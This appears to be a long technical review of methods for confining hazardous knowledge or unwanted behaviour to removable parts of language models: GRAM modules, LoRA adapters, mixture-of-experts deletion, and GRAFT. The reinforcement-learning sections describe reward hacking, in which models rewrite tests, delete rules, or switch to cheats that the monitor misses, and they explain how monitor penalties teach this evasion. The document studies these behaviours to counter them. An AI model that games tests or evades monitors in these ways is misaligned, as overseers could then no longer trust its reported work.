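Switching off the virology module at least had a specific effect. In a sentence about how the herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words. However, the researchers chose this sentence as an illustration.

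The switch can also take values between 0 and 1. As the researchers turned up the virology module, the ratio on virology rose steadily to 0.98 while the ratio on general text stayed about the same. A developer could therefore give a user partial access to a domain.

### Separate LoRA adapters

A developer can build something similar with LoRA. The developer trains the base model only on general text, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter on each restricted domain, with some general text mixed in. The public gets the base model, which is a filtered model, and the laboratory gets the base model plus the virology adapter. In the main experiment, each adapter had about as many weights as a GRAM module.

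The adapters matched GRAM on most measures and resisted the attack slightly better. A developer could also add an adapter for a new domain later without repeating the pretraining, whereas GRAM's domains have to be chosen before training starts.

The form of the added weights seems to matter little. In a test with 100 million weights, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained small MLPs the way they had trained the adapters, and the results depended mainly on the training method.

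The two methods differ more when a user needs several domains at once. The researchers compared the models with only the virology part on and with all four parts on:

| Model | General text | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, virology module | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GRAM, all four modules | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, virology adapter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, all four adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 |

GRAM lost only a little with all four modules on, although it had never trained with more than one on. Each adapter was trained to correct the base model without the others present, so the four corrections may interfere with one another when added together. GRAM's practice of running random modules on general text may reduce such interference, but Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. Their claim that one GRAM model supports 16 profiles depends on other combinations working this well too, and this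 comparison covers only all four together.

Adapters may also perform worse when there is more to learn. The restricted domains were small and the models were trained on the data only once, conditions that Roland and colleagues acknowledge favour LoRA.

### Removing half of the labels

In the experiments so far, every text had a correct label. Roland and colleagues also trained models of 400 million weights with half of the labels hidden. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled texts as general text, so the base model learned from any virology among them. GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules on unlabelled text. The researchers also made GRAM's modules much smaller, because the original sizes did not work well in this test.

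With all the modules off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the target domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for the other two. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, as in the earlier work on gradient routing.

After the fine-tuning attack, Roland and colleagues measured ratios of 0.76 for GRAM, 0.85 for filtering and 0.86 for LoRA. GRAM still did best, but its lead had shrunk from 0.25 to 0.09, so some of the target knowledge was probably still in the core and easy to bring back.

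The missing labels were also unrelated to the content of the texts. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or ambiguous virology papers, which may be the ones that differ most from what the virology module has already learned. Roland and colleagues list such errors for future work.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training data along with the model. The next table covers the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three domains. Each cell gives the average ratio on those three domains before and after the attack:

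| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 0.65 → 1.02 |
| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to filtering throughout, and removal worked better in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn domain-specific facts, which a model trained on filtered data has no other way to learn.

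The attack's design partly explains why resistance to it grew with model size. The attack always used about 500,000 tokens per domain, which was roughly 22 per cent of a domain's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent for the largest, so it became weaker relative to what the model had missed.

The ratios are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the domains they are supposed to lack. A falling ratio therefore does not mean that a larger model's public version is less dangerous than a smaller model's.

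One result does not fit the trend. GRAM's ratio on virology, which it was meant to keep, jumped from 1.02 at 2 billion weights to 1.51 at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in training. To save memory, they processed each batch in pieces, added up the gradients and then updated the weights once. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules' updates and weakened what the modules learned about their domains. The researchers had compensated by showing the model the restricted texts three or four times as often. At 5 billion weights, they stopped the leak but kept showing the restricted texts at the increased rate.

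A separate test on a model with 200 million weights, without the extra texts, supports this explanation. Stopping the leak raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on target domains at about 0.7. But the researchers ran that test only once and did not repeat the 5-billion-weight run with corrected settings. They believe those settings would have brought the virology ratio close to that of filtering and LoRA.

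### From research model to product

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Building it into a commercial training process would take considerable work. A provider would also need a way to check that a blocked module had stayed off.

Roland and colleagues have not tested how the separation is affected by instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They say it could strengthen or weaken the separation. For instance, if the instructions included questions about virology and the core learned from the answers, some of the removed knowledge could return to the part of the model that everyone uses.

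Two limits of the earlier routing experiments also apply here. All the measurements are of loss rather than performance on real tasks, and restricted knowledge may overlap too much with knowledge that everyone should have. The ratio of 0.76 on cybersecurity may be an early sign of this overlap.

GRAM could also make it safer to publish a model's weights, since a developer could delete the restricted modules first. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the research among "promising methods for improving the safety of open-weights models" (quoted in AE Studio, 2026). But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them for as long as they like, so this use depends most on how well the removal withstands much larger attacks than the one the researchers tried.

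### Models that work out the missing knowledge

A reader commenting on the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and work out any missing knowledge. A model without the virology module might still know enough chemistry and general biology to reconstruct part of what the module contained.

A reply pointed out that the same question applies to data filtering, and argued that both methods would still be useful. Its example was a user who gives an advanced model a large amount of virology text and asks it to derive instructions for a weapon. If the developer runs the model, the developer can monitor that text and step in before the model answers. The attacker also has to pay for the model to process millions of tokens, which would be unnecessary if the model already had the knowledge.

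This reply is reasonable for a model that only the developer can run. It is weaker for published weights, because nobody monitors users' prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could make good use of a passage containing the answer. The reply also covers only knowledge that the user supplies. If the model derives the knowledge from what its core already contains, the prompt has no suspicious text to flag, and the developer would have to monitor the model's reasoning and answers instead. The extra effort required would also be less of a barrier as models became cheaper to run and better at reasoning.

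## Blocking and removing experts in mixture-of-experts models

Developers have to build GRAM's fixed modules into a model during pretraining. Mixture-of-experts models already contain blocks, called experts, that run for only some tokens, a design developers adopted to save computation. If one expert in each layer were responsible for virology, a developer could block those experts for the public, or delete them, without changing the rest of the model.

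### How a router chooses experts

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. It gives expert i the score rᵢ = wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is the expert's row and x is the token's vector. The model runs only the K experts with the highest scores and weights their outputs by their shares:

gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ), summed over the K chosen experts

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose that a layer has four experts, that K is 2, and that each expert's output is a single number:

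| Expert | Score | Output | Share | Share with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | −1.0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Normally the model runs A and B, and the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4 = 8.4. To block A, the developer sets its score to minus infinity before the model picks the two highest-scoring experts. The model then runs B and C, and the output is 0.62 × 4 − 0.38 × 2 = 1.7. B's share more than doubles, and C processes a token it normally would not.

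Zero ablation instead leaves A among the chosen two and sets its output to zero, so B keeps its share of 0.27 and the layer's output is 1.1. Blocking D changes nothing for this token, because the router had not chosen it.

Deleting an expert and its row of the router has the same effect as blocking it permanently. Some models have a shared expert that processes every token without going through the router, so changing the router's scores cannot switch it off.

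### Whether ordinary experts specialise by subject

Recent studies disagree about whether experts specialise by subject, partly because they measure different things. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) compared the experts that three models used for different subjects. The overall overlap was about 0.87 in each model, where 1 would mean identical sets. It calls the experts that recur across subjects a "standing committee". Blocking one of them would probably affect the model on every subject, much like ablating a universal attention head.

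Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons within the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking its expert's share into account, and selected the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. When two samples of text were on the same subject, 58 to 74 per cent of the selected neurons were the same, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples on different subjects and about 6 per cent expected by chance.

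These neurons were unevenly spread across the experts. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held an unusually large number of the neurons selected for that subject alone, and together these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. The router also chose these experts more often for text on that subject, but it used them for other subjects too.

The selected neurons depended on the form of the text as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks from the same field shared about 35 per cent of their selected neurons, while two samples in the same form shared more than 60 per cent. A search for biology experts that used only multiple-choice questions could therefore find experts that handle the multiple-choice format rather than biology, as the search over attention heads apparently did with WMDP.

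Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into a single cluster if it covered one coherent topic, and into about 16.6 if they were a random assortment. The averages were 10.8 clusters for OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A broad subject such as medicine could easily span several clusters, but 11 is hard to reconcile with a single subject. One expert's description, for example, combined C and C++ programming directives with herbs and spices.

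Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a layer's dimensions. Second, training usually penalises routers for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

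Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They also found that a single neuron in an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in ordinary models did much worse. However, they picked the best neuron from any expert in any layer, and a mixture-of-experts model has far more experts to choose from.

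If they are right, experts are easier to understand than Lasy and colleagues suggest, but there is still no single expert for virology that could be removed. Very small experts may be an exception. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports clear, meaningful roles for rank-1 experts, which are about as simple as a single neuron.

### Names and usage rates

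Calling something "the Spanish expert" usually means that the router chooses it unusually often for Spanish. Suppose that it receives 20 per cent of Spanish tokens and 5 per cent of all others, and that Spanish makes up 2 per cent of the text. The share of its work that is Spanish is then

0.20 × 0.02 / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 7.5%

Deleting this expert would affect far more text in other languages than in Spanish. Its name describes a real preference but is little help in predicting what else the model would lose.

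The usage rate can also mislead because an expert that the router chooses may add almost nothing to the residual stream, as Herbst and colleagues point out. An expert with a share of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a share of 0.1 and an output of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than eight times as long. Herbst and colleagues therefore chose their example texts by the size of the expert's contribution.

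*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that routing patterns follow from how the model arranges its activations. Each routing score is a weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Texts may therefore go to the same expert because earlier layers gave their tokens similar vectors, regardless of what the expert does with them.

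Written descriptions of experts are still fairly inaccurate. Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert and another use the description to predict when the router would choose it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always predicting "chosen" would score 0.26. Descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 and 0.31 on this test, although the descriptions of most experts had scored above 0.8 on Herbst and colleagues' own, easier test.

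Blocking ordinary experts can still change a specific behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues, who could switch a model's refusals on and off by ablating a small set of experts. This shows that those experts contribute to refusals, but they may also do other things. A developer who wants an expert that can be removed without affecting other behaviour probably has to create one deliberately.

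### REX: making experts to be removed

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory describe a way to do this in a model that has already been trained. They call the method REX, for "relocating into removable experts", and tested it on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and every layer runs eight of its experts, plus a shared expert, for each token.

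REX first counts how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. An expert chosen for 30 per cent of hazardous tokens and 29 per cent of general ones would rank below one with rates of 12 and 3 per cent, because the router chooses the first about equally often for both kinds of text. The copies become the new experts, each with its own row in the router. REX also scales down the originals, by half for Qwen3.5 on biology, so that they compete less with their copies. Scaling them to zero would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

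The next stage works much like Selective Gradient Masking, with the new experts as the reserved weights. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the router. On general text, REX blocks the new experts and updates only the original experts and the router. As a result, training does not reinforce the original experts' hazardous knowledge.

Two extra losses train the router to separate the two kinds of text. The mass loss concerns z, the average share that goes to the new experts:

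on hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: 1 × max(0, z − 0.02)

These are the settings for Qwen3.5. The loss is zero once the new experts receive at least 75 per cent of the share on hazardous text and at most 2 per cent on general text. But even a tiny share means that a new expert is among the chosen eight. The rank loss therefore compares scores on general text:

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

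Here s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the new ones. If s is 1.20 and h is 1.15, the gap s − h and the loss are both 0.05. The loss falls to zero when the gap reaches 0.1. The loss matters because nothing blocks the new experts when an authorized user runs the full model, so the router has to avoid selecting them for general text.

In four of the six experiments, including the one with Qwen3.5 on biology, the researchers set the new experts' learning rate to zero. Training changed the router and the original experts, while the new experts kept what they had copied, although the term "relocating" suggests that knowledge moves from the old experts into the new ones.

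Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and cleans up the rest of the model with a light use of RMU. For an authorized user, the developer can put the new experts back. The table follows Qwen3.5 through these steps, with all scores in per cent:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| With new experts, after the router training | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
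| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

The main result is in the last two rows, where deleting the new experts from the cleaned model lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. The public version, however, scores 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model.

The third row shows how much knowledge remained. The original model scored 58.2 points above the chance level of 25 per cent, and deletion alone left 37.9 of those points (about two thirds). RMU removed most of the remaining points, but it tends to hide knowledge without erasing it.

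Jin and colleagues conclude from the last row that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge, since putting them back restores the score. But these experts process most of the hazardous text when they are present, so they may partly undo RMU's disruption and make the knowledge in the other weights usable again. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers did run a matched control on another model, Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts lowered its WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at an average of 78.9 per cent over five tries, and the MMLU scores were almost identical. The choice of experts clearly mattered, but deleting original experts that were as active on hazardous text as the new ones would be a harder test, because most randomly chosen experts would have been little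 used on such text.

The unintended losses were largest in subjects close to the target. On MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, while on all other subjects it fell from 81.7 to 79.0. A public user would therefore lose a good deal of the model's ordinary biology knowledge. The results for cybersecurity were also uneven. In Gemma 4, deleting the new experts lowered both the hazardous score and the school mathematics score by 9.5 points.

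### Fine-tuning before or after the deletion

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and compared REX with nine unlearning methods. The order of the steps made a large difference:

| Qwen3.5 on WMDP-Bio | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone, the best of the nine before fine-tuning | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 |
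| REX, fine-tuned after the deletion | 32.4 | 63.0 |

The second row shows the study's main result, in which a developer fine-tunes the full model and deletes the new experts just before release. During fine-tuning, the router sends text related to the hazardous subject mainly to the new experts, so deleting them removes much of what the model relearned.

The public version doesn't include those experts, so the last row is the relevant one for published weights. The score of 63.0 per cent is almost the same as the 62.9 per cent after deletion alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of the deletion. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, at 64.6 and 64.3 per cent, but Gemma 4 recovered less.

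The researchers had removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from it. This also made the test milder than a real attack, because an attacker would fine-tune the public version on biology. The results above do not show how quickly that would work.

### Deciding who may use an expert before the router runs

REX leaves the choice of experts to a trained router, which can make mistakes or respond to a cleverly worded prompt. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (August 2026), the independent researchers Huang and Singh took this choice away from the router. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, froze all the original weights, and trained the new experts to use software tools.

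A trusted system outside the model marks each request as authorized or not. For authorized requests, the code sets the scores of all the public experts in those two layers to minus infinity. For all other requests, it does the same to the private experts. The router picks the top experts from the rest. Nothing in the prompt can alter the mark, and a missing or badly formed mark counts as a refusal.

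Huang and Singh separate three claims about such a system:

- private experts never run on an unauthorized request
- training changes only the private experts
- the private experts make the model better at something

They tested the first claim with 64 scenarios, including some in which users impersonated administrators or the system processed authorized and unauthorized requests together. These scenarios produced 96 decisions to deny access, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. The researchers also attached independent counters to all 32 private experts, and the counts matched the router's records exactly.

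If failures occurred at random, 96 clean results would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per cent. The design is a stronger reason for confidence, because an expert with a score of minus infinity cannot be chosen. The audit mainly tests whether the surrounding software applies the rule correctly, for instance when it reuses stored computations from an earlier request. The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot change the weights or the code, so it does not apply to published models.

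For comparison, Huang and Singh trained LoRA adapters with almost the same number of weights and put them behind a similar switch. The counters recorded nearly 2.9 million adapter calls when the switch was on, and still recorded 1,225 when it was off. A developer who checked only the switch's setting would have missed those 1,225 calls. Huang and Singh limit this finding to their own implementation, and a better-written switch might well reduce the number to zero.

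The benefits of the private experts were less reliable than the lock. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Test of tool use | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks similar to the training data | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| 75 tasks from another benchmark | 50.7 | 72.0 |
| 160 sealed tasks | 15.0 | 14.4 |

The researchers opened the sealed tasks only once, after fixing every setting. The gain disappeared on those tasks, so an unauthorized user did as well as an authorized one even though the lock worked perfectly. On the second benchmark, the LoRA adapters scored 70.7 per cent, nearly as high as the private experts.

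Proof that an expert did not run is not proof that the model lacks the knowledge. Huang and Singh acknowledge this and do not claim to have removed anything. REX is an even clearer example, because Qwen3.5 still answered 62.9 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly after the new experts were deleted and before the RMU step. An operator needs an execution audit to show that the lock works and a test of the locked model to show what knowledge remains.

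### FlexOlmo: experts trained on data that nobody shares

What remains after a deletion depends on which weights learned from the target data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), a team led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), designed a model in which only one expert per layer learns from a given private collection. They had in mind organisations such as hospitals, which may want to contribute to a model without handing over their data and may later want to withdraw.

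Each organisation receives the same public model and copies its MLPs to make a new expert. It then trains a mixture of two experts, the public one and its own copy, keeping the public expert and the attention modules frozen. All the new experts are thus trained to work with the same public expert, although they are never trained with each other. Without this shared training arrangement, the combined model's average score in a smaller test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

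Each organisation trains only its own row of the router, starting from an average vector that represents a sample of its texts, and Ai2 stacks the rows into one matrix. Since each row was trained only against the public expert's row, the researchers subtract a constant from the new experts' scores, so that each must outscore the public expert by a clear margin.

The full model combined a public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers simulated the private collections with data they already had. The model has 37 billion weights and runs four of its eight experts for each token. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

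Keeping the data apart lowers performance compared with training on the same amount of data together. In the smaller test, with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, but 51.5 with twice as much, which let it see as much data as FlexOlmo had.

To withdraw a collection, the developer deletes its expert and its row of the router. No other expert learned from those texts, so no further cleanup is needed. An optional final training step makes the removal slightly less complete, because it tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

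This guarantee covers data, but a capability can come from other sources. The public model, which was trained on web text with news articles filtered out, scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. In mathematics it scored 8.2, compared with 48.5, so the added experts supplied most of that ability. Removing a virology expert from such a model would be worthwhile only if the developer had also kept virology out of the public data and the other experts' training data.

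An organisation that shares an expert also reveals a little of its data. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations for each. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost word for word, and the mathematics expert's weights, used alone in an ordinary model, reproduced 1.6 per cent. A model that was not trained on the collection reproduced 0.1 per cent. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect the weights.

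## Confining unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

A developer may want to remove habits that a model learns by trial and error, as well as knowledge it learns from text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic test gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the test is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests its program has to pass.

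The model produces its attempts to cheat during training, so developers can't filter them out in advance as they might filter out virology papers. They can have a monitor check each attempt and penalize the ones it flags. But monitors miss some kinds of cheating, and those kinds still increase the model's reward after the penalty has removed the gain from the others.

### What a penalty teaches

Ward, Hu and colleagues, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, illustrate this with a small model that answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer receives a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, the faulty reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor flags the last three words but misses "indeed".

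The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that a group contains only three answers and that the penalty is 2. The last two columns show each reward minus the group's average. They leave out the division, which does not change the order of the answers:

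| Answer | Reward | Flagged | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | −0.07 | +0.6 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | +0.03 | −1.3 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | +0.03 | +0.7 |

The penalty discourages "actually", but the answer with "indeed" now scores higher than the other two. In the experiment, the penalized model consistently used "indeed", so the monitor flagged nothing. Discarding flagged answers would not help either, because the answer with "indeed" would still score 0.1 higher than the plain one.

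Cloud and colleagues saw the same problem in 2024 with an agent on a five-by-five grid. They wanted it to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost, but they could check only some of the squares, and the agent could see which ones. When they penalized it for reaching a ghost on a watched square, it learned to avoid those ghosts but still went to nearby unwatched ones. They then used the episodes they could check to train two experts, one for each destination, and ran only the diamond expert at the end. With 5 per cent oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much.

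In both of these cases, the researchers built the monitor's blind spot themselves. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used more realistic monitors, some of them probes and others separate language models, while training Qwen3-4B to write code. With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked as well or better, even when they were only 70 per cent accurate. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well penalties based on it will work.

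Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged attempts from training, which gives the model less information about the monitor than a penalty does. Models trained with a probe as the monitor still learned to cheat, and those trained with a language model as the monitor did no better than with a penalty. Easier problems and more capable monitors helped, but the researchers conclude that no method fully stopped the cheating without some loss of performance.

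### Two adapters, one of them disposable

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues proposed GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which uses the monitor to decide where the model learns and leaves the reward alone. It freezes the original weights and adds two adapters, each a small group of neurons, to the MLP in every layer:

output = MLP(x) + R(x) + D(x)

The developer will keep R and delete D. Both adapters add nothing at first. Each training step then has four parts:

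1. With both adapters on, the model attempts a batch of tasks, and the faulty test scores them as usual.
2. The monitor flags some of the attempts as cheating.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only D, at double strength.
4. With D off, the model attempts tasks from a separate "anchor" environment that offers no way to cheat. These attempts update only R.

Because the monitor never changes a reward, "actually" and "indeed" still earn 1.1 each, and the model gets no extra reward for switching to the word that the monitor misses. The model may cheat throughout training, but the monitor still detects much of that cheating, which therefore trains only D.

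Flagged attempts update one adapter at double strength for the same reason. An unflagged attempt updates two adapters, so updating only one at normal strength would halve the push towards flagged answers. "Indeed" would then become more likely relative to "actually", and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty. The researchers also had to modify the optimizer, because it normally rescales each weight's updates by their recent size, which would have cancelled the doubling.

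GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the group's average. They tend to score highly, so including them would make the attempts that train R look worse than average overall. In the banana example, the average becomes 1.05, so the plain answer gets −0.05 and "indeed" gets +0.05. This group would still push R slightly towards "indeed". GRAFT does not directly block undetected cheating, and it works only if R learns little from such cheating.

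LoRA adapters separated the two behaviours less well, although Roland and colleagues had found that the form of the added weights mattered little in GRAM. Both LoRA adapters add a correction to the same weight matrix W, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each correction could take any value, the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be identical, so every unflagged attempt would train both adapters in the same way. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this effect in real LoRA adapters.

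### Cheating at a number game

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a number game. Given the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the model has to write an expression that uses each number once, such as 44 + 19 + 35. It returns both its solution and the code that tests it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes that test. The model can cheat by making the test always pass, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case where the model made the test always pass, but it didn't catch the other two kinds of cheating.

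| Model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deleting D | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deleting D | 1.6% |

The penalized model stopped using the first cheat and deleted the rule instead, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model honest. In the third row, the matched control, the researchers deleted an adapter of the same size but had not used the monitor to route updates. This control shows that deleting an adapter was not enough by itself.

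GRAFT also kept what the model had learned about the game. In a version of the game with no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the base model's according to the paper's main text, but 19 points above it (79.2 per cent against 60.2) according to an appendix. Training on just the anchor tasks, which were ordinary programming problems, improved the model's play only slightly.

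Two rival methods encourage cheating during training so that the model has less need to learn it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, and preventative steering adds a direction to the activations, much like a persona vector. The developer removes the instruction or direction after training. Both methods reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the resulting models solved fewer problems than those trained with GRAFT. However, when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and problems solved.

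The undetected cheats never became common during training with GRAFT. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT avoids encouraging them, but not that deleting D would remove them once the model had learned them.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues tested that second possibility with SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, in six simple environments that included the colour questions. In some, the model used undetected cheats throughout GRAFT's training. After they deleted D, the model cheated less than with any other method and still did better than the base model on the real tasks. Penalizing or discarding flagged attempts left high rates of undetected cheating.

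The monitor still affected some of the reward in these runs. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same tasks with D off and penalized attempts the monitor flagged. This penalty applied to only 128 of the 640 attempts in each step. In another version, they used prompts without a loophole as the anchor, and GRAFT eliminated cheating even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. However, the anchor attempts may account for the better task scores in that version.

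GRAFT needs some form of anchor because the rest of its training never runs the model in the form the developer will release. R could come to depend on D, and unflagged attempts may store useful skills in D, which the developer then deletes. Without anchor training, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the base model's in another. Leaving out anchor training made no significant difference in the number game, although Ward and colleagues suspect that it would in longer training.

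The method also depends on which cheats the monitor detects. In an addition task, the model earned extra reward for the same four words as in the banana example, but the monitor caught only "indeed". When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor missed only "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60 per cent of the time. Before training, 14.7 per cent of its answers had contained a rewarded word, and the original monitor would have missed only 2.8 per cent. Most of the early cheating therefore used "indeed", which the reversed monitor missed, so D probably had few examples to learn from.

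Missing cheats at random did less harm. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheats it could recognise, GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially. At every detection rate, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than penalised models but often did worse on the real task.

GRAFT failed completely in a harder version of a sorting task, where copying the unsorted list earned a reward on some prompts. The model copied the list on every prompt, even when this earned nothing, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better.

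### Why R learns so little from undetected cheating

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a model that already earns a high reward with a detected cheat has less to gain from finding another, which fits the results of the number game. Second, if D has already made undetected cheats likely, each attempt at one causes a smaller update. Third, D may absorb a larger share of the update because it already contains features related to cheating, just as reserved weights absorb updates from unlabelled virology texts.

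The first reason cannot explain the results in the small environments where undetected cheats continued throughout training. There is little evidence yet for choosing between the other two. In their small environments, Ward and colleagues did not see the large difference in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had measured with Spanish stories.

D seems to learn something broader than a single trick. With D on, Qwen3-8B cheated on 39.6 per cent of a set of programming problems that were not in its training, compared with 9.9 per cent with D off and 11.5 per cent for the base model. It cheated mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which was not possible in the number game. However, D hardly changed the rate of cheating in four of five versions of the problems that looked less like the training prompts.

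### A tendency and the knowledge behind it

A model that no longer rewrites tests may still be able to, so it is important to check whether it cheats when someone encourages it to.

Ward and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The examples came from stronger models acting as coding agents, and half involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples had labels, and these updated only D. The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to look for ways around the intended solution.

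With that instruction, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest examples each cheated on roughly 30 per cent of the tasks, and the control without routing cheated on about 80 per cent. Without the instruction, the cheating rate was below about 5 per cent for nearly every method, and the control without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

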